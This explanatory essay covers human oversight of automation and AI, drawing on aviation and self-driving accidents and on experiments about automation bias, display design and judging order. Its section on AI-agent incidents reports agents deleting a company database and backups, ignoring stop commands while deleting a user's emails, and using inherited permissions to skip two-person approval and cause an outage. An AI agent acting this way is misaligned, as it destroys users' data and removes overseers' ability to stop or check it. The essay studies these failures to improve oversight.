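The flight director, an instrument that shows pilots where to point the aircraft, may also have misled the pilot. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that the instrument may have displayed commands to keep the nose up. The flight recorder did not store these commands, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. A bank that wants to learn from its mistakes would need to record what its AI reviewer displayed to the loan officer, as well as what each of them decided.

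The two copilots also had trouble sharing control. In Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447*, a pilot commenting on the cockpit recording finds no clear understanding between them about who was flying. The junior copilot was meant to be flying, but the senior one moved the controls at some points. An A330's two control sticks are not mechanically linked, so one pilot cannot feel what the other is doing. AVweb quotes the French investigators at the BEA, who concluded that the failure to understand the situation and the breakdown in the crew's cooperation "fed on each other".

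### Automation surprises

Long before these accidents, David Woods and Nadine Sarter (1998) looked for a common pattern in such cases. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* draws on simulator studies, surveys of pilots, incident reports and accident investigations. They defined an *automation surprise* as a situation in which a crew is surprised by something the automation does or fails to do. It begins with a misunderstanding, for example when a pilot forgets which mode the autopilot is in, or when the autopilot changes mode by itself. The crew then has a wrong idea of what the automation is doing, and doesn't realize it until the aircraft does something unexpected.

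Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour and not from the displays that show what the automation is doing. By then there may be too little time to recover. They concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions come together:

- The machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The user's understanding of how the machine works has gaps.
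- The machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Asiana 214 fits this description closely. The autothrottle changed mode without an explicit command, the trainee misunderstood that mode, and the only sign of the change was a message that nobody read. The Tempe crash fits less well, because the operator had stopped watching rather than mistaken one mode for another. A clearer display of the car's mode would have helped little unless it also got her attention.

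The idea needs adjusting for decisions made on paper, where mistakes can take much longer to surface. When an aircraft flies past its intended altitude, the crew can see within seconds that something is wrong. If a loan officer wrongly believes that her AI reviewer checks for forged payslips, she may not find out for years unless she plants one as a test.

### How small problems grow

Woods and Sarter also described the *going sour* accident. It starts with a seemingly minor event that the crew could recover from. A series of misjudgments, omissions and misunderstandings between people and automation then turns it into a disaster. On Air France 447, the starting event was a temporary loss of speed readings.

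Automation can hide such a decline, as it did on the 747 Norman describes, where the autopilot compensated for a failing engine. But a situation can also get worse when automation hides nothing. On Asiana 214 the falling speed was displayed throughout, and on Air France 447 a stall alarm sounded.

What Woods and Sarter call the *escalation principle* better explains why these situations are hard to stop. As trouble grows, people have more to monitor, work out and tell each other. A machine that is awkward to use therefore causes most of its extra work when they have the least time for it. An AI reviewer that asks the officer a question about each unusual file would be no trouble on a quiet day, but during a wave of fraud it would ask the most questions when she was busiest.

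Woods and Sarter say that going sour accidents are rare because skilled people usually interrupt the sequence and because several things have to go wrong together. They warned against responding to an accident with only a small local repair, such as moving a display or reminding crews of a rule. Each repair may help a little, but the next accident will combine different problems. Their own remedy, designing and training the people and the machine as one team, is sensible but much less specific. Small repairs can also be worthwhile. In Tempe, leaving the Volvo's own automatic braking switched on would probably have prevented the death or made the collision far less severe.

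### Incidents with AI agents

Aircraft crews train for years to supervise a machine with a fixed set of functions, whereas most users of AI agents have no such training and can ask an agent to do almost anything. Wang and colleagues studied what goes wrong between these agents and the people who use or encounter them.

The researchers began with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, as of 17 June 2026. They searched for the names of agent products, for an "agentic" label, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction with people. This left 695 incidents. Each could involve several of the 12 kinds of failure they defined, so the counts for the 12 kinds add up to 1,142.

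The table shows three kinds that matter for oversight. Wang and colleagues call autonomy low when a person is involved in each thing the AI does, and high when the AI takes the lead and the person only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 | An AI tool wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps went live with it. |
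| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. |
| Somebody tried to stop the AI or hand the task to a person, and it did not work | 42 | 25 | 17 | An agent began deleting a woman's emails and ignored the stop commands from her phone. She had to reach her computer to end the program, and lost more than 200 emails. |

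Most strikingly, 54 of the 60 failures with no time to intervene happened at high autonomy. This is partly a matter of definition, because a chatbot's user can usually still decide not to act on a wrong answer, so there is seldom an action under way to stop. Still, the result fits what happened in Tempe, where the design relied on a human to intervene but left her almost no time to do so.

In another incident, an agent bypassed a form of joint oversight. Amazon normally required two people to approve a change to its live systems. In December 2025, an engineer assigned Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's special access, which let it skip the second approval. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Requiring two partners to agree works only if neither has permission to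 act alone, so an agent should not be able to use the permissions of the person who is meant to check it.

From such cases, Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up an agent as well as on how good the AI model is. The cases make this plausible, but the researchers compared different products over ten years, not the same model set up in different ways. Most of the high-autonomy incidents date from the later years, so some of the differences may come from newer products or from changes in what journalists report.

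The counts also cannot show how common each failure is, because the collections over-represent severe cases, consumer products and English-language news. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed around 230. The 152 errors that "went undetected" include only those that somebody eventually noticed and reported.

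### The limits of case reports

Anyone who reads an accident report already knows which signal mattered. Woods and Sarter observe that outsiders then wonder how the crew could have missed something so important. On Asiana 214 the vital message was the word HOLD, but the pilots saw it among many other readings while configuring the aircraft, talking to air traffic control and trying to get back to the right height. Hindsight also makes remedies look better than they are. A reader can easily imagine an alert that would have saved the woman in Tempe and forget the false alarms it would have given on other trips.

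Reports also rarely count the times when the same arrangement worked. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. On her first loop that evening, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road, and nothing happened. Her oversight was at least as bad then, but without the later crash no investigator would have heard of it. Similarly, AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that Boeing had used the same autothrottle logic in all its wide-body aircraft since the early 1980s, and that an Asiana instructor knew of at least three earlier times it had confused pilots. Nobody knows how many other crews were confused and recovered, so we cannot tell from the accident how dangerous the design is.

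Case reports also do not compare people working with the machine to people working without it. The NTSB's figures for Tempe allow only an unreliable comparison. At the traffic level measured after the crash, about 60 million vehicles would have driven north on that road in ten years, and the records for the previous ten years list no injured pedestrian there. Uber's cars killed one pedestrian in about 50,000 trips. But investigators examined that stretch of road only because an automated car had killed someone there, and a single death is not enough to estimate a rate.

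There is not even a rough comparison between the two airliners and similar flights without an autothrottle. Pilots on such flights would have known that they had to control the speed, but they would also have had more to do during a difficult approach. The investigators could not test which of these would have mattered more.

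## Experiments on catching an AI's errors and a colleague's

Unlike accident reports, experiments can compare people who follow a machine with people who follow a colleague on the same job. Few experiments do this, and most compare people who use an AI with people who work alone. Those can show that an AI leads people into error, but not that a colleague would have done so less often. The direct comparisons therefore deserve the most weight, and the most detailed is the Strasbourg simulation of double reading.

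### An AI or a radiologist as first reader

Sossavi and colleagues ran a simulation using the cases of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system acted as first readers, and four other radiologists then each judged all 220 cases as second readers. For each case, one random draw decided whether the second reader saw the AI's boxes or a radiologist's, and another decided whether the reader was told whose they were.

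The second readers had read a page about the AI's accuracy and its common failures. The researchers had set the AI to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did, but at that setting it raised many more false alarms.

Each breast counted separately, so the four second readers made 1,760 judgments.

| First reader's judgment | Number | Second readers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 of them |
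| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Dismissed 193 of them |
| Found a cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 of them |
| Rightly passed a healthy breast | 998 | Raised 55 new false alarms |

These counts combine AI and human first readers. To separate the two, Sossavi and colleagues used a statistical model to compare cases in which the first reader was equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high after the AI as after a radiologist. If the chance of a correct decision after a radiologist were 50%, it would be about 68% after the AI.

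Even so, the final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first. The table compares the first readers' own results, for all the women, with the final results.

| First reader | Sensitivity, first and final | Specificity, first and final | Accuracy, first and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6%, then 85.2% | 71.5%, then 79.5% | 74.0%, then 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.3%, then 90.7% | 84.5%, then 83.6% | 84.5%, then 85.0% |

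The second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, but the AI had raised too many for them to make up the difference. The paper's abstract reports the final figures in the AI row as the AI's own results, although they include the second readers' corrections. Someone who read only the abstract would overestimate the AI and miss how much the second readers had corrected.

Sossavi and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage came mainly from false alarms. Missed cancers are the more worrying error, and the paper does not report separately how many of the AI's misses the second readers caught, but the final figures allow a rough estimate. About 27 cancers went undetected with the AI first and about 18 with a radiologist first. Of the 27, the AI had marked 13 that the second reader then dismissed. That leaves about 14 that both partners missed, compared with about 18 when both were human.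 The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that the AI's misses were harder to notice. The second readers had trouble recognising when the AI was right, since they dismissed no cancers that a radiologist had marked.

Distrust of the AI cannot fully explain those 13 dismissals, because in six of them the second reader did not know who had drawn the box. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were subtle, that the many false alarms overloaded the readers, or that some boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the right spot.

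The doubled odds also need caution, because the model compares errors that are equally wrong but may not be equally hard to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those about tiny deposits and only 21% of those about harmless lumps. If the radiologists' false alarms concerned lumps more often than the AI's did, the radiologists' errors would have been harder to dismiss regardless of the second readers' attitude to AI.

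Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a human also helped, raising the odds of a correct final decision by a factor of 1.58. The abstract attributes this to learning that the first reader was an AI, but the analysis combined AI and human first readers. The reported correction rates, 13.6% with the identity hidden and 19.1% with it disclosed, are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts, which imply that second readers corrected nearly half of all first readers' errors.

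One author works for Hera-MI, which sells the AI. The study took place at a single centre, included far more cancers than ordinary screening would find, and did not use the women's earlier mammograms. Sossavi and colleagues therefore advise reading the results as a comparison between the two kinds of first reader, not as rates to expect in a real programme.

### The same wrong advice under two names

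*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a stricter test. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributing it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

Naming an AI as the adviser did not make its mistakes noticeably harder to catch. This fits the prediction that people who see only a finished verdict will miss an error about equally often, whoever made it. But Sánchez gives no figures for the two groups, so it is unclear how large a difference the experiment could have missed. The human expert also did not hesitate or answer questions, which a colleague in the room might have done.

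Another direct comparison measured effort instead of caught errors. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis in which people put coloured cotton balls into gift bags, once alone and once with either a person or a robot. They filled as many bags, and as accurately, in every arrangement. Those who worked with the robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend. The task did not involve checking a partner's work.

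### Checking after a robot and after a person

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. To see whether people do this when working with machines, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. About half the students worked alone. The others checked pictures that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with its findings marked in red. The researchers had scripted the marks so that the robot caught every defect in the first three-quarters of the task and missed five in the last quarter.

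The students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time on each picture and uncovered about the same share of it with a small viewing window. Cymek and colleagues concluded that the students who followed the robot had looked at the defects without taking them in. This is a problem for any organisation that judges reviewers' care by the time they spend on a file.

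The evidence is fairly weak. By the usual standard, the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which considers only the direction the researchers predicted. The more important problem for the comparison with a colleague is that the control group worked alone, so although the study shows that people may search less attentively after a reliable robot, they might do the same after a reliable person.

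Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, ran a similar experiment with a supposed human partner. Participants searched noisy images for the letter E. The second inspectors saw marks that they believed another person had made, but these marks were also scripted.

| | After a robot | After a person |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's record in the first three-quarters | Marked every defect | Marked the targets correctly |
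| Partner's failure in the last quarter | Missed 5 of 24 defects | Marked none of 9 targets |
| Found by people working alone | 4.2 of the 5 | 3.2 of the 9 |
| Found by people checking after the partner | 3.3 of the 5 | 3.1 of the 9 |

Only the students who followed the robot did clearly worse than people working alone, so the robot's misses seemed harder to notice than the person's. This may be because the two partners failed in different ways. The robot kept marking most defects, so nothing suggested that it had become less reliable. The human partner stopped marking anything, which the second inspectors could notice. They searched slightly more of each image in the last quarter, while the other groups searched less. The letter task was also so hard that people working alone missed almost two-thirds of the targets, which left less room for a partner to make things worse.

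Other experiments show that a human colleague with a good record can have the same effect as the robot. Cymek recounts an earlier study in which people checked the quality of chemicals after a partner who was nearly always right. They checked less carefully than people working alone and missed more of the remaining defects. In another study, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and overlooked more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

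Adding a second person to monitor an automated system does not always improve oversight. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which crews of two noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, two people who shared the job of checking an automatic system together verified no more of its decisions than one person working alone. Each person may have left the checking to the other.

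Joint work can still improve results despite some loafing. In the letter experiment, a first and a second inspector between them found 6.1 of the nine targets in the last quarter, about twice as many as one person working alone. Over the whole experiment, the second inspectors also averaged 0.4 false alarms each, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

### When an AI marks nothing

The most direct evidence on cases that an AI misses comes from an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service judged 60 examinations with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

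The study had only ten readers and, by design, unusually many AI errors. It also lacked a human first reader, so it cannot show whether an image left unmarked by a colleague would have misled the readers as much. The Strasbourg study did have human first readers, and its second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that a first reader had missed (38%), but nobody measured how many of the 52 they would have found unaided. A study that combined the two designs could compare the effects of a colleague's errors and an AI's.

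### When an AI gives the wrong answer

An AI can mislead people with a wrong answer as well as with silence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

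| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems that hospitals use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. As in most of these experiments, the AI was an adviser, and no group received the same suggestions from a colleague.

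How well experts catch an AI's mistake may depend on whether it is a false alarm or a miss. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that very experienced radiologists were much less likely than inexperienced ones to follow AI suggestions that made an image seem too suspicious. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only seven with it. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Together with the Strasbourg results, these findings suggest that experts are fairly good at dismissing an AI's false alarms, which they can check by looking at the marked spot.

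People trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some could consult a language model with serious errors planted in its suggestions for three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than the physicians whose model had no planted errors. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm from the errors.

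### Joint Activity Testing

Average results can hide how badly people do when an AI is wrong. An AI that helps slightly in 95 cases and causes a disaster in five may look useful overall. Joint Activity Testing, which researchers at Ohio State University developed in 2020, is a method for finding such failures before an organisation starts to use a system. Its main steps are:

1. Choose realistic cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly.
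2. Have people judge these cases with and without the AI, and with different displays if the designers are considering several.
3. Measure how well the people and the AI do together, and report the results separately for good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) used the method with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI output, a predicted probability of an emergency, notes that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

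*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without the AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100% is possible because the measure is how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose nurses without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4. A 100% fall would close that three-point gap, and a larger fall would mean that the nurses worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

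The AI made many of these errors on cases that the nurses judged easily when they worked alone. The nurses could see the evidence that contradicted the AI, but Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that even notes that did not support the AI's prediction had little influence compared with the prediction, which was shown as a solid red bar. Follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, not that they had become lazy or left the decision to it. More effort, the remedy for complacency, would therefore not have been enough.

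The experiment had no condition in which a senior nurse supplied the same percentage, so it does not show whether an AI's number is more persuasive than a colleague's. Such a condition would be easy to add. A hospital that wants to replace a human second reader with an AI could test each alongside a first reader on the same difficult cases and compare what the two pairs miss.

### When the outcomes contradict the AI

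In the experiments so far, people never found out whether the AI had been right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover an AI's mistake if they saw the results of their decisions. In the first of two online experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

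The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the right answer was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

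A person who follows a label also shapes the evidence she sees. The physicians in the second experiment treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients and then watched most of them recover, which seemed to confirm both the label and the drug. They saw far fewer untreated patients in that group, whose recovery would have shown that the drug was unnecessary. A loan officer who always refuses the applicants her AI flags has even less evidence, because she never learns which of them would have repaid.

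This habit does not seem to require an AI. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with members of the public, and only the later experiments explicitly told participants that the label came from an AI. The physicians' opinions about AI also made no significant difference. Both findings suggest that the label itself caused the errors, although no single experiment compared an AI's label with a doctor's. The task was also much simpler than medical practice. The physicians had no patient histories or other tests, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental.

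Doctors describe their own behaviour differently. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British heart specialists what they would do if an AI contradicted them. Most of the reported answers were to treat the AI's view as advice and seek confirmation through further tests, another look at the data or a second opinion. The difference may arise because these specialists imagined they had already reached their own diagnosis, whereas the physicians treating fictitious patients saw the AI's label first. People may also overestimate how critical they are.

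### Which of an AI's errors are harder to notice

These experiments do not support the claim that an AI's errors are generally harder to notice than a colleague's. The same wrong advice did similar harm whether it was attributed to an AI or to a colleague. In Strasbourg, second readers corrected the AI's false alarms more readily than a radiologist's, and the rough figures for missed cancers do not suggest that they corrected the AI's misses less readily.

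A narrower and more plausible claim is that a bad case an AI fails to mark is hard to notice if the AI has a good record and is still marking other cases correctly. The British readers' results and the robot experiment both support this, though neither included a human partner. The chemical and proofreading studies found that a colleague with an equally good record can also make people less careful. The practical difference may be that an AI can achieve such a record more often, and that people have less reason to keep checking as its mistakes become rarer.

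The effort of checking probably matters too. A radiologist needs only seconds to look at a box on an image, but a doctor checking a language model's diagnosis of a complicated illness has to redo much of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests this may be why, in a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 hardly changed their scores (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not test this explanation. If it is right, it should apply equally to a colleague who hands over a long written opinion and isn't available to discuss it.

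People in these experiments saw only a set of boxes, a few marks or a name from their human partner. They could not watch a colleague work or ask what she was unsure about, so the theory that hesitation and passing remarks reveal a colleague's errors remains untested. If it is right, a bank whose two loan officers talk through their files has more to lose from an AI partner than a hospital whose radiologists exchange only marks.

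## Experiments on what to show the human, and when

When an AI replaces a colleague, the organisation can decide exactly what the human partner sees of the AI's work and when. A loan officer could see the AI's verdict, its confidence, its reasons or the documents it relied on, or she could see nothing until she has judged the offer herself. The following experiments compare whole displays, whereas the economists' disclosure model covered only how precisely to report one number.

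In most of these experiments the AI gave advice, so a higher score may only mean that people followed good advice more often, not that they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

### Evidence without a verdict

An experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind comes closest to joint oversight, because people and an AI checked the work of another AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. The checkers had to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The AI checker worked in five steps:

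1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selected useful quotations.
4. It wrote out its reasoning about each claim.
5. It rated each claim and then the whole sentence.

The AI did this 50 times for each sentence. Its verdict was the most frequent rating, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that rating.

The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The human checkers were 475 online workers not selected for skill in fact-checking. Several of them rated each sentence, and their majority verdict was correct for 80.6% of the sentences. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

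Jain and colleagues then tested ten forms of assistance, each on a separate group of people and with a different combination of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. People who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the AI too much. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. With this second group's help on the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the AI's share of the work stayed the same, the group must have judged about 85% of those sentences correctly.

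This result makes sense if finding evidence and judging it are separate skills. The verdict of an AI that is right 60% of the time is of little use to people who are right 71% of the time, but the AI may still find the web page that settles the question. Similarly, a bank's AI could show a payslip beside the employer's entry in the company register without giving a verdict on whether the payslip is forged.

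As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A bank that chooses a display by testing it on new officers should test it again after they have used it for a while. The experiment's correct answers came from other, more careful human raters, so it could not detect mistakes that those raters shared.

### Likely answers and explanations

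In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried to get similar gains on a wider range of tasks. Their 1,886 questions included ones about graduate-level science, long reading passages, and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a transcript. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the questions where it was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

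On the 122 test questions of this kind, individual participants were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the AI's help, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%). Seeing the AI's answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The participants mostly improved by adopting correct answers, not by catching errors. They also tended to stick with the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

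Another method broke each question into smaller ones, asked people to answer those on which the AI was less than 80% sure, and had the AI combine the results. This helped with questions that divide naturally, such as those that need several separate web searches. But the method never produced a right answer on the 17 test questions that were transcripts of possible deception. The AI's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and not about whether the assistant was acting suspiciously, so people's answers had no bearing on deception. If a bank's AI reviewer decides which questions about a loan offer to send to the officer, it may likewise never ask her about the problem that matters.

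On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so displaying it would have given people no useful information. This is one reason why dividing the full set of test questions between people and the AI raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to detect reliably. Another reason is that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have added more.

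In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them for a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The other radiologists received a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

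| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | How often they repeated a wrong diagnosis that had a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, each with a short justification | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
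| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the AI's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were about as likely to repeat the AI's wrong diagnoses as those who saw hardly any explanation.

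Part of the gain came from GPT-4, which was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning also accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more readily. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but it made no significant difference in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. GPT-4 gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, so the figures on catching errors depend on very few cases.

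The result for the list is more surprising because doctors often write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. A loan officer could make the same mistake if her AI reviewer listed three possible problems with an offer but missed the real one.

### Who judges first

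Cognitive forcing changes when the human sees the AI's judgment, whatever the display contains. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders with 70 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using their usual reference sources, and then consulted the AI. Both groups also saw a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis, and could discuss the case with the AI.

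Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. Those who went first had scored 75% before seeing the AI's work. The three-point difference could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first, a significant difference.

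This is weaker evidence against cognitive forcing than it seems, because the AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis (90% in the abstract), so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order is better for catching them. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

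The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues compared the physicians' and the AI's diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI went first, its answer included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases. When it had already received the physician's answer, this happened in 48%, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An organisation that treated this agreement as confirmation would be counting one opinion twice. A bank can prevent this by running the AI on a loan file before the officer adds her notes, and hiding the result until she has recorded her own judgment.

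*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), an opinion article about business oversight, summarises a trial of cognitive forcing published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

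The physicians sometimes overruled the AI. It was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there meant that a physician had disagreed with it. But most did not report a problem with the system, so a hospital relying on such reports would have learned of the failure late.

One group of physicians judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their results. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is surprising, because an independent judgment should help most when the AI is always wrong. One possible explanation is that the researchers had also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard in that block with what they saw on the screen, so their first judgments may have been poor, and they may have been reluctant to change them. The difference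 may also be due to chance, because the groups were small and Neely gives no margin of error. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and the researchers call the results initial evidence.

Other research on the order is also mixed. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on an AI after making an initial decision. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy if they arrived before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. People may become harder to influence once they have committed to an answer, which could explain both results. This would protect them from bad advice but also make good advice less useful.

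In joint oversight, having the officer judge before she sees the AI's verdict also helps by exposing disagreements. If she always sees the verdict first, her agreement with it is much weaker evidence that either is right.

### Warnings and nudges

A simpler measure is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to imagine they were doctors and classify pictures of fictitious tissue. The correct answer depended only on whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI label appeared above each of the first 60 pictures. The label was wrong for all ten pictures with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for all the others. The students then classified 25 pictures without the AI.

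| What the students read about the AI beforehand | Errors on the pictures it labelled wrongly | Errors on the same kind of picture after it was gone | Their estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the work with the AI, by which time the uninformed students had begun to follow the wrong labels more often. This was the only clear difference between the groups. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The averages point that way, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant.

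The uninformed students also gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, which was 17%. They had apparently noticed that the AI made mistakes, but they still followed its wrong labels. The warning had no visible downside, since students who received it did about as well as the others on the pictures that the AI labelled correctly. A student who doubted a label could check it by looking at the cells, but such a check is seldom possible with a loan application.

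In a second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can make errors and be biased also reduced participants' tendency to carry the AI's mistakes into later work. In a third, warned participants who had the AI still made more errors than participants who worked alone, so the warning only partly offset the harm done by the wrong labels.

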